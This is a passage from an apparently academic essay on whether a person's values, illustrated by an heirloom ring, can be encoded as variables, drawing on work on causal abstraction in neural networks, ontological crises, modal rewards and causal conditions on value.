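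Even so, the final variable for causes records only whether an action is the best one. Suppose the owner can lock the ring in a safe, leave it in the drawer or throw it into the sea, with expected utilities of 100, 99 and 0. The method merges the drawer with the sea. If the safe turns out to be full, she can't use the merged variable to choose between the other two. Stopping after the third step would avoid this, because that step merges only causes with equal utility. But the method would still need her utilities for the outcomes, so we couldn't use it to find out whether she would miss the brooch.

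### Inferring values from variables

If people choose variables partly for their own purposes, we should be able to infer what someone cares about from the variables they choose. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, tested whether people make this inference. In one of their stories, the share of pupils who qualify for an advanced algebra class differs between four kinds of school.

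| School | Share who qualify |
|---|---|
| Majority white, few recent immigrants | 60% |
| Majority non-white, few recent immigrants | 45% |
| Majority white, many recent immigrants | 25% |
| Majority non-white, many recent immigrants | 10% |

A simple summary of these figures includes only the number of recent immigrants, while a detailed one also includes the racial majority. If a school counts as adequate when at least 30% of its pupils qualify, both kinds of school with few recent immigrants pass, and the simple summary loses nothing that matters. If the threshold is 50%, only one of them passes, so the detail is worth keeping.

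Kinney and Lombrozo told 289 participants the pass mark and asked which summary belonged in a report. The choice depended strongly on the pass mark (χ² = 65.42, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.48). Another 147 participants read that one teacher had given the simple summary and another the detailed one, then said which teacher favoured the 30% mark. As predicted, 68% chose the teacher who gave the simple summary, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 71% for the story about schools, 75% for one about swimming classes and 63% for one about bicycle ownership, though the bicycle result could be due to chance. In a further experiment, 416 participants learned the summary and the pass mark and inferred the underlying figures. Their answers mostly followed the predicted pattern.

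So people do treat a choice of variables as evidence about values, although almost a third of the participants drew the opposite conclusion in a problem with only two possible answers. The "values" were also just two pass marks, and inferring those is very different from working out what somebody treasures. As Kinney and Lombrozo point out, such an inference also doesn't reveal why a person wants the information. Someone may record race to correct an injustice. Similarly, a land register with a column for how each owner acquired the field suggests that its designer cared about honest titles, but the designer may only have feared lawsuits.

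Kinney and Lombrozo think that an agent's utilities help to explain why she uses a category, but that the data constrain her too, so they do not conclude that categories are mere projections of our interests. The detailed summary suits a pass mark of 50% only because one figure is above 50% and the other is below it. Similarly, the values of the heirlooms' owner determine whether it matters that her mother wore something, but not which things her mother wore.

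Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, studied which level of detail people choose. Seventy participants experimented on flasks with different temperatures, colours and weights to work out how they affected each other, and then had to bring certain properties to target values. Before each experiment, they chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. Over the four tasks, the share for medium rose from 35% to 46%, while coarse fell from 25% to 17%.

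Dai and colleagues explain these choices with a measure they call representational empowerment. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of changes to its own model can carry about the resulting model. In practice, they compare models by the goals each one enables the agent to achieve. With four possible changes, the measure is 2 bits if each reliably leads to a different set of achievable goals and 0 if all lead to the same set. On tasks left out of the fitting, it predicted participants' choice of detail better than measures of how much they would learn about the flasks. Participants who used medium detail more often also achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.24). The simulations give stronger evidence that the measure is useful. When artificial agents chose their level of detail by information gain instead, their accuracy at recovering the causal structure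 in new tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a separate experiment by Dai and colleagues, a language model invented symbols for planning in small grid worlds, and the system kept only the symbols that helped to achieve sample goals. When a later task required moving one object next to another and a third next to a fourth, every method they tried succeeded less than 15% of the time. All the sample goals had concerned a single object or the agent itself, so a symbol for "next to" could not have helped to achieve them. A modeller who asks the owner only about the qualities of single objects could miss the owner's relational values in the same way.

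### When any encoding can be made to fit

Research on neural networks shows that a perfect match can mean little. To learn how a network solves a task, researchers sometimes propose an algorithm and check whether it is a causal abstraction of the network. They look for an alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes the network's internal activity in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, copy the coordinates for one variable from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the intervention accuracy.

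Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there are no limits on the map, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network in this sense, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer of the network.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
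- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a unique trace, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the trace and set an internal state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

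Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable for the order of the names. With a complicated map, the intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random settings, which could not do the task. Linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of the network's activity, came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

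Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, find spurious matches even when the maps are restricted to linear ones. They begin with an absurd hypothesis, that a language model uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". Suppose a normal model has an extra neuron that registers gender but isn't connected to anything later. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let the gender neuron g be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another quantity, n, controls the verb, and the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

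The map replaces g and n with

p = g + n and q = g − n.

For "man", p is −4 and q is −2. For "woman", p is 2 and q is 4. If we copy p from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, p becomes 2 and q stays at −2. Translating back gives n = (p − q)/2 = 2, so the model now writes "the man are". The intervention has the effect the absurd hypothesis predicts, but only because the map combines an idle neuron with the one that controls the verb.

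Sutter and colleagues found such a match in a real language model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a match for a hypothesis researchers had taken seriously, that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. Changing the supposed variable changed the answers as predicted. But when they removed it from the model, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on that variable, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

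### How far the comparison with values goes

The full history of the owner's things corresponds to the network's internal activity, the encoding corresponds to the alignment map, and a simple account of her attachment, such as "she treasures what her mother wore", corresponds to the algorithm. In both cases, because each detailed state is unique, an unrestricted mapping can look up the required answer. An encoding that matches all her known judgements is therefore no evidence for the account unless something limited the choice of encoding. Showing this for values doesn't require a theorem with five assumptions, since a table of whole histories always fits.

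Spurious matches can occur here too. Suppose the owner keeps her mother's things in a velvet box and trusts that whatever is in the box belonged to her mother. If we move the shop-bought ring into the box, she will guard it, and if we move her mother's ring out, she may give it away. Whether a ring is in the box predicts her behaviour under every such intervention, but it isn't what she values, because she would be upset to learn what we had done.

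The comparison fails in one important respect, because an encoding of the owner's value doesn't have to describe how she reaches her judgements. A claim about a network's algorithm describes how the network computes its answers, so it can be wrong even if it predicts every output correctly. The encoding represents her value if it agrees with all the judgements she would make when fully informed. It may still misdescribe her reasons, but the reductionist reply didn't promise to explain her psychology.

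### Circularity and simplicity

A reductionist can also say that using the owner's verdicts is harmless when the aim is to record values we already know. If she has judged everything in the house and wants a list for her executor, "precious" is the ideal variable. Circularity matters only when the model has to cover cases she hasn't judged. Even then, we can use her verdicts to find a rule that doesn't mention them. Linguists do this when they ask native speakers which sentences sound right, then use the answers to write a grammar in terms of nouns and verbs.

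Simplicity can limit which rules we accept. Short descriptions are rare, as the count of ring histories showed. If the owner had answered 40 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that any rule shorter than 20 bits would fit all her answers is less than 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, which is under one in a million. A short rule that fits is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern. A rule that just lists her 40 verdicts is no evidence of one, because such a list could be written for any set of answers.

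However, the length of a rule depends on the language. "Her mother wore it" is short in English, but we could invent a language in which the shortest word means "her mother wore it or bought it on a Tuesday". Franklin-Hall makes a similar point about whether a variable counts as a single feature or a list of alternatives. The modeller should therefore choose the vocabulary before seeing the judgements. Even then, the simplest rule may be wrong, because the owner's attachments may be complicated.

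### Predicting judgements held back

The best check is whether the encoding predicts judgements that weren't used to choose it. For the heirlooms, the test could go as follows.

1. Describe 80 objects in full, including who owned, wore and gave them. Some can be imaginary.
2. Ask the owner whether she would accept a perfect copy in exchange for each one. Repeat some of the questions later to see how consistent she is.
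3. Give the modeller her answers for 40 objects and lock away the rest.
4. The modeller writes down the variables, how to fill them in, and a rule that turns them into answers.
5. Somebody who has never seen her answers fills in the variables for the other 40 objects.
6. Apply the rule and compare the results with the answers in the locked half.

The fifth step enforces independence, because nobody can fill in "precious" for a new object without asking her. A list of the first 40 verdicts passes that step but doesn't cover the other objects, so any predictions about them would be guesses.

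Suppose the rule gets 34 of the 40 right. If she treasures half of the objects, the chance of doing this well by tossing a coin is about 4 in a million. But if she treasures only 8, always predicting "she wouldn't mind" gets 32 right, so 34 is unimpressive. Even the best rule will average only about 38 if she gives the same answer 90% of the time when asked twice and her slips are random.

The modeller should use the locked half only once. A useless encoding has a 4% chance of getting at least 26 of 40 right by luck. If the modeller tries twenty unrelated useless encodings on it and reports the best, the chance that at least one scores this well is about 56%.

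How we divide the objects matters as much as how many we hold back. In their experiments on randomly initialised models, Sutter and colleagues measured the 100% accuracy on sentences they had not used to fit the map. The maps failed only when the new sentences also contained new names. A random half of the objects may likewise be too similar to the other half. If everything her mother wore is also in the velvet box, "in the box" will work as well as "worn" in any random division. The locked half should therefore include whole kinds of object that the modeller has not seen, such as furniture or letters, and cases that separate facts that usually go together, such as an heirloom on the kitchen windowsill.

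The questions should also describe each situation truthfully and completely. If we studied how the owner treats things when she is mistaken about their past, we would learn what makes her believe something was her mother's, not what she values.

Passing the test is good evidence that an encoding isn't empty, but only for the kinds of cases tested. Each person also needs a new test, since the owner's sister may treasure quite different things.

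Two encodings may both pass and still differ on an object nobody thought to include. The modeller can then describe that object to the owner and ask her about it. Four well-chosen yes-or-no questions can be enough to pick one encoding from a shortlist of sixteen. But if she thinks about the brooch and doesn't know whether she would mind losing it, further research into the brooch may not help, and whoever assigns its utility will be deciding for her.

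## Whether the encoding survives a change of world model

An encoding that predicts the owner's judgements today still uses the terms of one world model, such as "ring", "wore" and "gave". She or any software that acts for her may later describe the world in different terms.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), De Blanc calls a change of world model an ontological crisis if it leaves the agent's goal undefined. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the old utility function no longer has any inputs.

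An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own perceptions, since the list of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build agents care about the agents' effects on the world, and any signal an agent receives is only a proxy for those effects. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a framework for updating causal models, calls it "perhaps reasonable" to assume that an agent can always observe her own utility, though its results don't depend on that assumption. The assumption is false for the ring's owner, who might never notice if the ring were swapped.

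### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. Either dependence can involve chance. His method translates a utility function U from an old model to a new one as follows.

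1. Look for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over the old states, and another map that goes back the other way.
2. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. For instance, translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Compare what the two models predict the agent will observe as well.
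3. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total error. De Blanc measures error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities under φ.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells (0.503 and 0.496). The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, which is what most people would expect. He calls the method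 ad hoc and impractical for large models.

The rings show a more basic limitation. Suppose the owner's old model has two hidden states. Her mother's ring is either in the left drawer, which has a lock, or the right drawer, which doesn't. She assigns a utility of 100 to the first state and 0 to the second. Each day she can swap the rings or leave them alone, and all she ever observes is one ring in each drawer.

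De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, so it can't use the names of the states. But the owner's two states differ only in name, since they lead to the same observations and a swap turns each into the other.

| New model | Best translation | Utility after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Two states with the same structure as before | Either of two matches, which fit equally well | 100 when her mother's ring is in the locked drawer, or 100 when the other ring is |
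| One state, "a ring in each drawer" | Half to each old state | 50, whatever she does |

In the first row, both matches have zero error, so chance determines which one the program finds. In the second row, let p be the probability that φ assigns to "her mother's ring is on the left". Translating an old state into the single new state and back gives an error of −ln p when her ring is on the left and −ln(1 − p) when it is on the right. The sum of these two errors is smallest when p is ½. The second row is also the more likely outcome, because a model built only to predict observations doesn't need two states.

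In either case the owner still has a well-defined utility function, so nothing warns her that it no longer represents what she values.

A trace of the ring's past would help break the tie between the two matches. Suppose the left drawer smells of her mother's perfume on 51% of days when her mother's ring is in it, and on 49% of days when the other ring is. The right match then predicts the smell slightly better than the wrong one. De Blanc's program might still settle on the wrong match, because it searches by small improvements, and every mixture of the two matches predicts the results of swaps worse than either match alone. It would be more reliable for the owner to point to her mother's ring on the day the model changes and require the translation to respect this. That works only if she knows which ring is her mother's and the new model distinguishes the two in some way.

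*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves exact conditions under which a hidden variable can be safely translated between world models. The theorem concerns two agents who agree on the probabilities of certain observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, which means that once we know its value, learning one observation doesn't help us predict the others. One agent can then guarantee that her variable is a function of the other's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that each observation alone determines it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium satisfies both conditions, since it can be measured from any large chunk of the gas.

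Redundancy is necessary because the other agent could use either observation as his hidden variable. For her variable to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either observation alone. The theorem also has an approximate version for variables that nearly satisfy the conditions.

The owner has no such guarantee, because no observation reveals which of two identical rings is which. The history of a well-documented heirloom comes closer to having one, because a will, a photograph or a letter might each be enough to establish it. Even without a guarantee, a translation can succeed if the new model happens to keep the distinction.

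### People face the same difficulty

De Blanc ends by noting that people also go through ontological crises, a point Wei Dai develops in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the coins and other objects it takes as inputs.

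According to Wei Dai, the self, other people and "dumb matter" are basic in our everyday models, although not in physics. In such a model, pain is like a tag attached to a person, and selfishness is easy to specify because one object is already labeled "self". An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

People can usually still act on their values after learning physics. Wei Dai suggests that this is because we never fully translate those values into the new model. We keep the old model and values, and use physics only for certain predictions. Someone can learn that gold is mostly empty space and still treasure a gold ring. Wei Dai thinks this is a clever solution but doubts that it would work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds, because it would then be unclear what "self"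 referred to. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, since evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly.

One reader of Wei Dai's post distinguished things that aren't fundamental from things that aren't real, and thought the second kind much harder to deal with. Rings aren't fundamental, but they are real arrangements of matter, so a physical model still contains something for the owner to value. The ghosts in *The Pointers Problem* have no counterpart in a physical model.

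Another reader proposed a general solution. Some physical process in a person's brain takes in the world and produces her everyday model, and another process turns that model into a judgement of value. Together they form a function from the physical world to value, which the new model can represent. This is a good reply to the claim that no translation could exist. But the function includes the person's mistakes. If a jeweller deceives the owner, her brain produces a model in which she still has her mother's ring, and the function returns a high value. To correct this, we would have to ask what her brain would produce if she knew the truth, and someone would have to state that truth in the new model's terms.

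### Values about what is possible

A new world model may also keep all the old objects and change only what can happen to them. This matters to anyone who values a possibility. For example, the owner may want to always be able to bring the ring home, whether or not she ever does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study such values in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They compare the ordinary reward of a Markov decision process, R(s, a), with a modal reward, R(s, a, τ). Besides the state s and the action a, a modal reward can depend on the transition function τ, the rules that give the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Their theorem has two parts:

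- For any modal reward and any fixed τ, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way.
- No single ordinary reward does this for every τ, unless the modal reward's dependence on τ was vacuous.

To prove the first part, we put the actual rules into the modal reward and treat them as constant. A value is "vacuous" if a single ordinary reward gives the right ranking under all rules, as it would if changing the rules only doubled every reward. The second part follows directly from this definition, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular value is vacuous. An example with three states shows that the owner's value isn't.

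Suppose the ring can be at home, in a museum or in a pawnshop. The museum pays her 1 euro a month to hold the ring, and the pawnshop pays 2. She subtracts 10 for every month the ring is somewhere it can't come home from. In one environment, both places return the ring on request. In another, the pawnshop never returns it, so the transition from pawnshop to home is missing. The totals in the table start with one month at home and give each month 0.9 times the weight of the month before.

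| Plan | Monthly reward if both return it | Total | Monthly reward if the pawnshop doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send it to the museum and leave it there | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Send it to the pawnshop and leave it there | 2 | 18 | −8 | −72 |

An ordinary reward is enough for either environment alone, with the pawnshop worth 2 in one and −8 in the other, but no single ordinary reward works for both. None of the three plans involves asking for the ring back, so each plan produces the same sequence of places and actions in both environments. An ordinary reward must therefore give each plan the same total in both and rank the plans the same way, but the owner ranks the pawnshop first in one environment and last in the other.

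The example separates two claims. The first is that for every world model, some function of its states captures the value. The second is that a single function captures the value in every world model. The argument from supervenience supports only the first, because it starts with a fixed set of possible situations. A value captured only in this sense may need a new encoding whenever the rules change, and someone who understands the value has to supply it.

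Comparisons of formal languages for stating goals can hide this difference. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 such languages. It counts one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The modeller can write a new objective for each environment, so even the most expressive language may not provide one objective that carries over between environments.

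A reductionist can reply that the rules of the world are facts too, and the utility function can take them as an input. This is a good reply, because the owner's modal reward is already a single function that works in both environments. It comes from adding a variable, though the variable now describes what can happen as well as what does. The variable need not be large. If the ring could be in any of 20 places, and each place might or might not return it, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of rules. But the owner's value depends on only one bit for each place, which records whether the ring can get home from there.

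Skalse and Abate sketch a program that could learn such a variable, though they have not built it. The program would separately estimate how well it could perform the side task of returning to the start, and its reward would depend on that estimate. They argue that such values are useful in practice because a robot trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it avoids states close to harm as well as harm itself.

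The reply assumes that the new model still has states we can recognise as "home" and "pawnshop". If it doesn't, the owner has to translate those terms before she can ask whether there is a route between them.

### A causal condition on value

Many changes to a world model are smaller than this and add just one variable. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a principle that allows the owner to revise her utility function in only one place after such a change.

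The principle concerns conditional value, which is what one fact adds to the value of another:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

In a causal graph, arrows run from each variable to its direct effects, and a variable's ancestors are its direct and indirect causes. Vassend's condition is that once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, the value it adds can depend on no other variables except its ancestors.

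Suppose a doctor is considering an antibiotic that may relieve a patient's symptoms but may also cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Given that the patient will have relief and no reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug. It still affects the drug's expected utility, because it changes the probability of a reaction.

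The condition applies only if the graph is value sufficient, meaning it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. Someone might think the value of drinking orange juice doesn't depend on which medicine she takes. If the juice and her medicine together cause a nasty side effect, her graph is missing a shared effect, and she should add it.

Under the condition, total utility is the sum of one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. A modeller who adds a variable must therefore add a term for it and reconsider only the terms for its direct causes. If a model has 50 variables and the new one has two direct causes, the other 48 terms stay the same.

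The modeller also needs far fewer judgements when first asking for the utilities. Vassend's rough upper bound for 50 yes-or-no variables with at most two direct effects each is 50 × 2³, or 400, judgements. A complete table would need 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### Adding a provenance variable

Let W be whether the owner's mother wore a ring, and K whether the owner keeps it. The owner's utility is 100 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Suppose nobody knows whether her mother wore it, so W has no influence on K, and the model contains no variable that both affect. Vassend's condition then requires the values of W and K to add up, so that keeping the ring is worth the same whatever its past. But for the owner, keeping it is worth 100 if her mother wore it and nothing if she didn't.

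Her value therefore violates the condition, unless the graph has left out a shared effect. The obvious candidate is J, whether she still has something her mother wore. If we add J with a utility of 100, we can set the terms for W and K to zero without changing the rest of the model. This is the local revision that Vassend describes. But J follows from W and K by definition, not causally, just as the gap between Anna's and Ben's savings follows from the two amounts. By Woodward's requirement, it therefore doesn't belong in the same causal graph. A modeller can include it anyway, but the graph is then no longer purely causal.

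One could instead call the owner unreasonable. Vassend defends the condition partly by appealing to causal decision theory, which holds that an act's value should depend only on what the act brings about. Someone who cares about the past for its own sake may reject that premise. Vassend claims only that his premises are widely applicable and that rational decisions should often satisfy the condition.

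Vassend also stresses that the condition leaves room for history. It doesn't exclude a variable's ancestors, so someone can value a state differently depending on what caused it. A strict consequentialist would probably want to exclude the ancestors too. He also thinks the condition is compatible with the view that an act's value depends on its motive, as long as the motive is a variable in the model.

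However, there is less room for history than this suggests. Suppose a grandfather's forgery led to an inheritance, which led to his grandson's present holding of a field. The forgery's only direct effect in this graph is the inheritance. With the inheritance held fixed, the condition implies that the value of the forgery doesn't depend on the present holding and, because value independence is symmetric, that the value of the present holding doesn't depend on the forgery. A neighbour who thinks the forgery makes the grandson's title bad would violate the condition if the inheritance variable recorded only that the field changed hands. She could satisfy it if the variable also recorded whether the title was good at the time. The one-bit record of good title does this, since each transfer passes it on to the next.

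The condition doesn't cover some commitments. In Vassend's example, the badness of lying may depend on whether utilitarianism is true, which can't be a cause or an effect. Neither can the rule that a later ship is the original if it contains most of the original planks. If the owner of a relic changes her mind about that rule, the variables and arrows in her model stay the same, so the condition doesn't determine which of her utilities to revise.

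### When "event", "owner" and "same object" change their meaning

History variables depend on what counts as an event. Suppose the owner's record has one bit for whether anybody has ever moved the ring, where "moved" means that it went from one drawer to another. Her new model also distinguishes handling, and she decides that her real objection is to strangers handling the ring. If the old bit is "yes", somebody has handled it, because nobody could have moved it otherwise. If the bit is "no", she can't tell, since a visitor might have picked it up and put it back. A video of the bedroom would show who had handled it. The smallest sufficient record keeps only the distinctions that matter under the present definitions, so it is the least useful record when the definitions change.

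Relational variables often depend on institutions. Suppose the encoding is "her mother was the sole owner", and a new law treats everything either spouse bought during a marriage as having belonged to both. The variable changes from "yes" to "no", although the family's past is the same. "Her mother wore it" would not change, but it isn't always the better encoding, because some people want their values to follow the rules. Someone who cares that farmers hold their fields lawfully, for example, may accept that a land reform changes who the lawful owners are. The modeller needs to know whether "owner" means the owner under the rules in force when she wrote the encoding or under whatever rules apply later. The past judgements of the person whose values she is encoding may not reveal this if the rules have never changed.

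Clara's concern for equality survives some changes of world model perfectly. If the country adopts a new currency, dividing by the exchange rate recovers the old amounts and her old score. But if Anna and Ben marry and pool their savings, the new model has one amount where there used to be two. We could say that each now owns half, so the gap is zero, or that they don't really share the money equally because Anna controls the account. Only Clara can say which fits what she cared about.

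Identity links survive a change of world model in ordinary cases. In a physics of fields, a ring is a long-lasting pattern, and the ring in the drawer today continues yesterday's pattern under any plausible rule, even if it has lost a few atoms. The links may not survive when the rules disagree. Suppose Athens tracks its relics by their planks, then adopts a model that records only the form and location of ships. The value of 100 moves from the ship rebuilt from the original planks to the repaired one, although the city's stated goal is still to preserve Theseus's ship.

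Values about bare identity survive a change of world model least well. In Adams's example of two globes, either Castor or Pollux could disappear, but a purely qualitative model has only one state for both futures, "one of the two globes has disappeared". De Blanc's method would translate this state half into each of the old ones, so if someone living on Castor values survival at 100 and disappearance at 0, the new state is worth 50 to them. They could no longer express a preference for Pollux disappearing instead of Castor. Someone could add a variable for Castor back to the new model only if they could still tell which globe was Castor.
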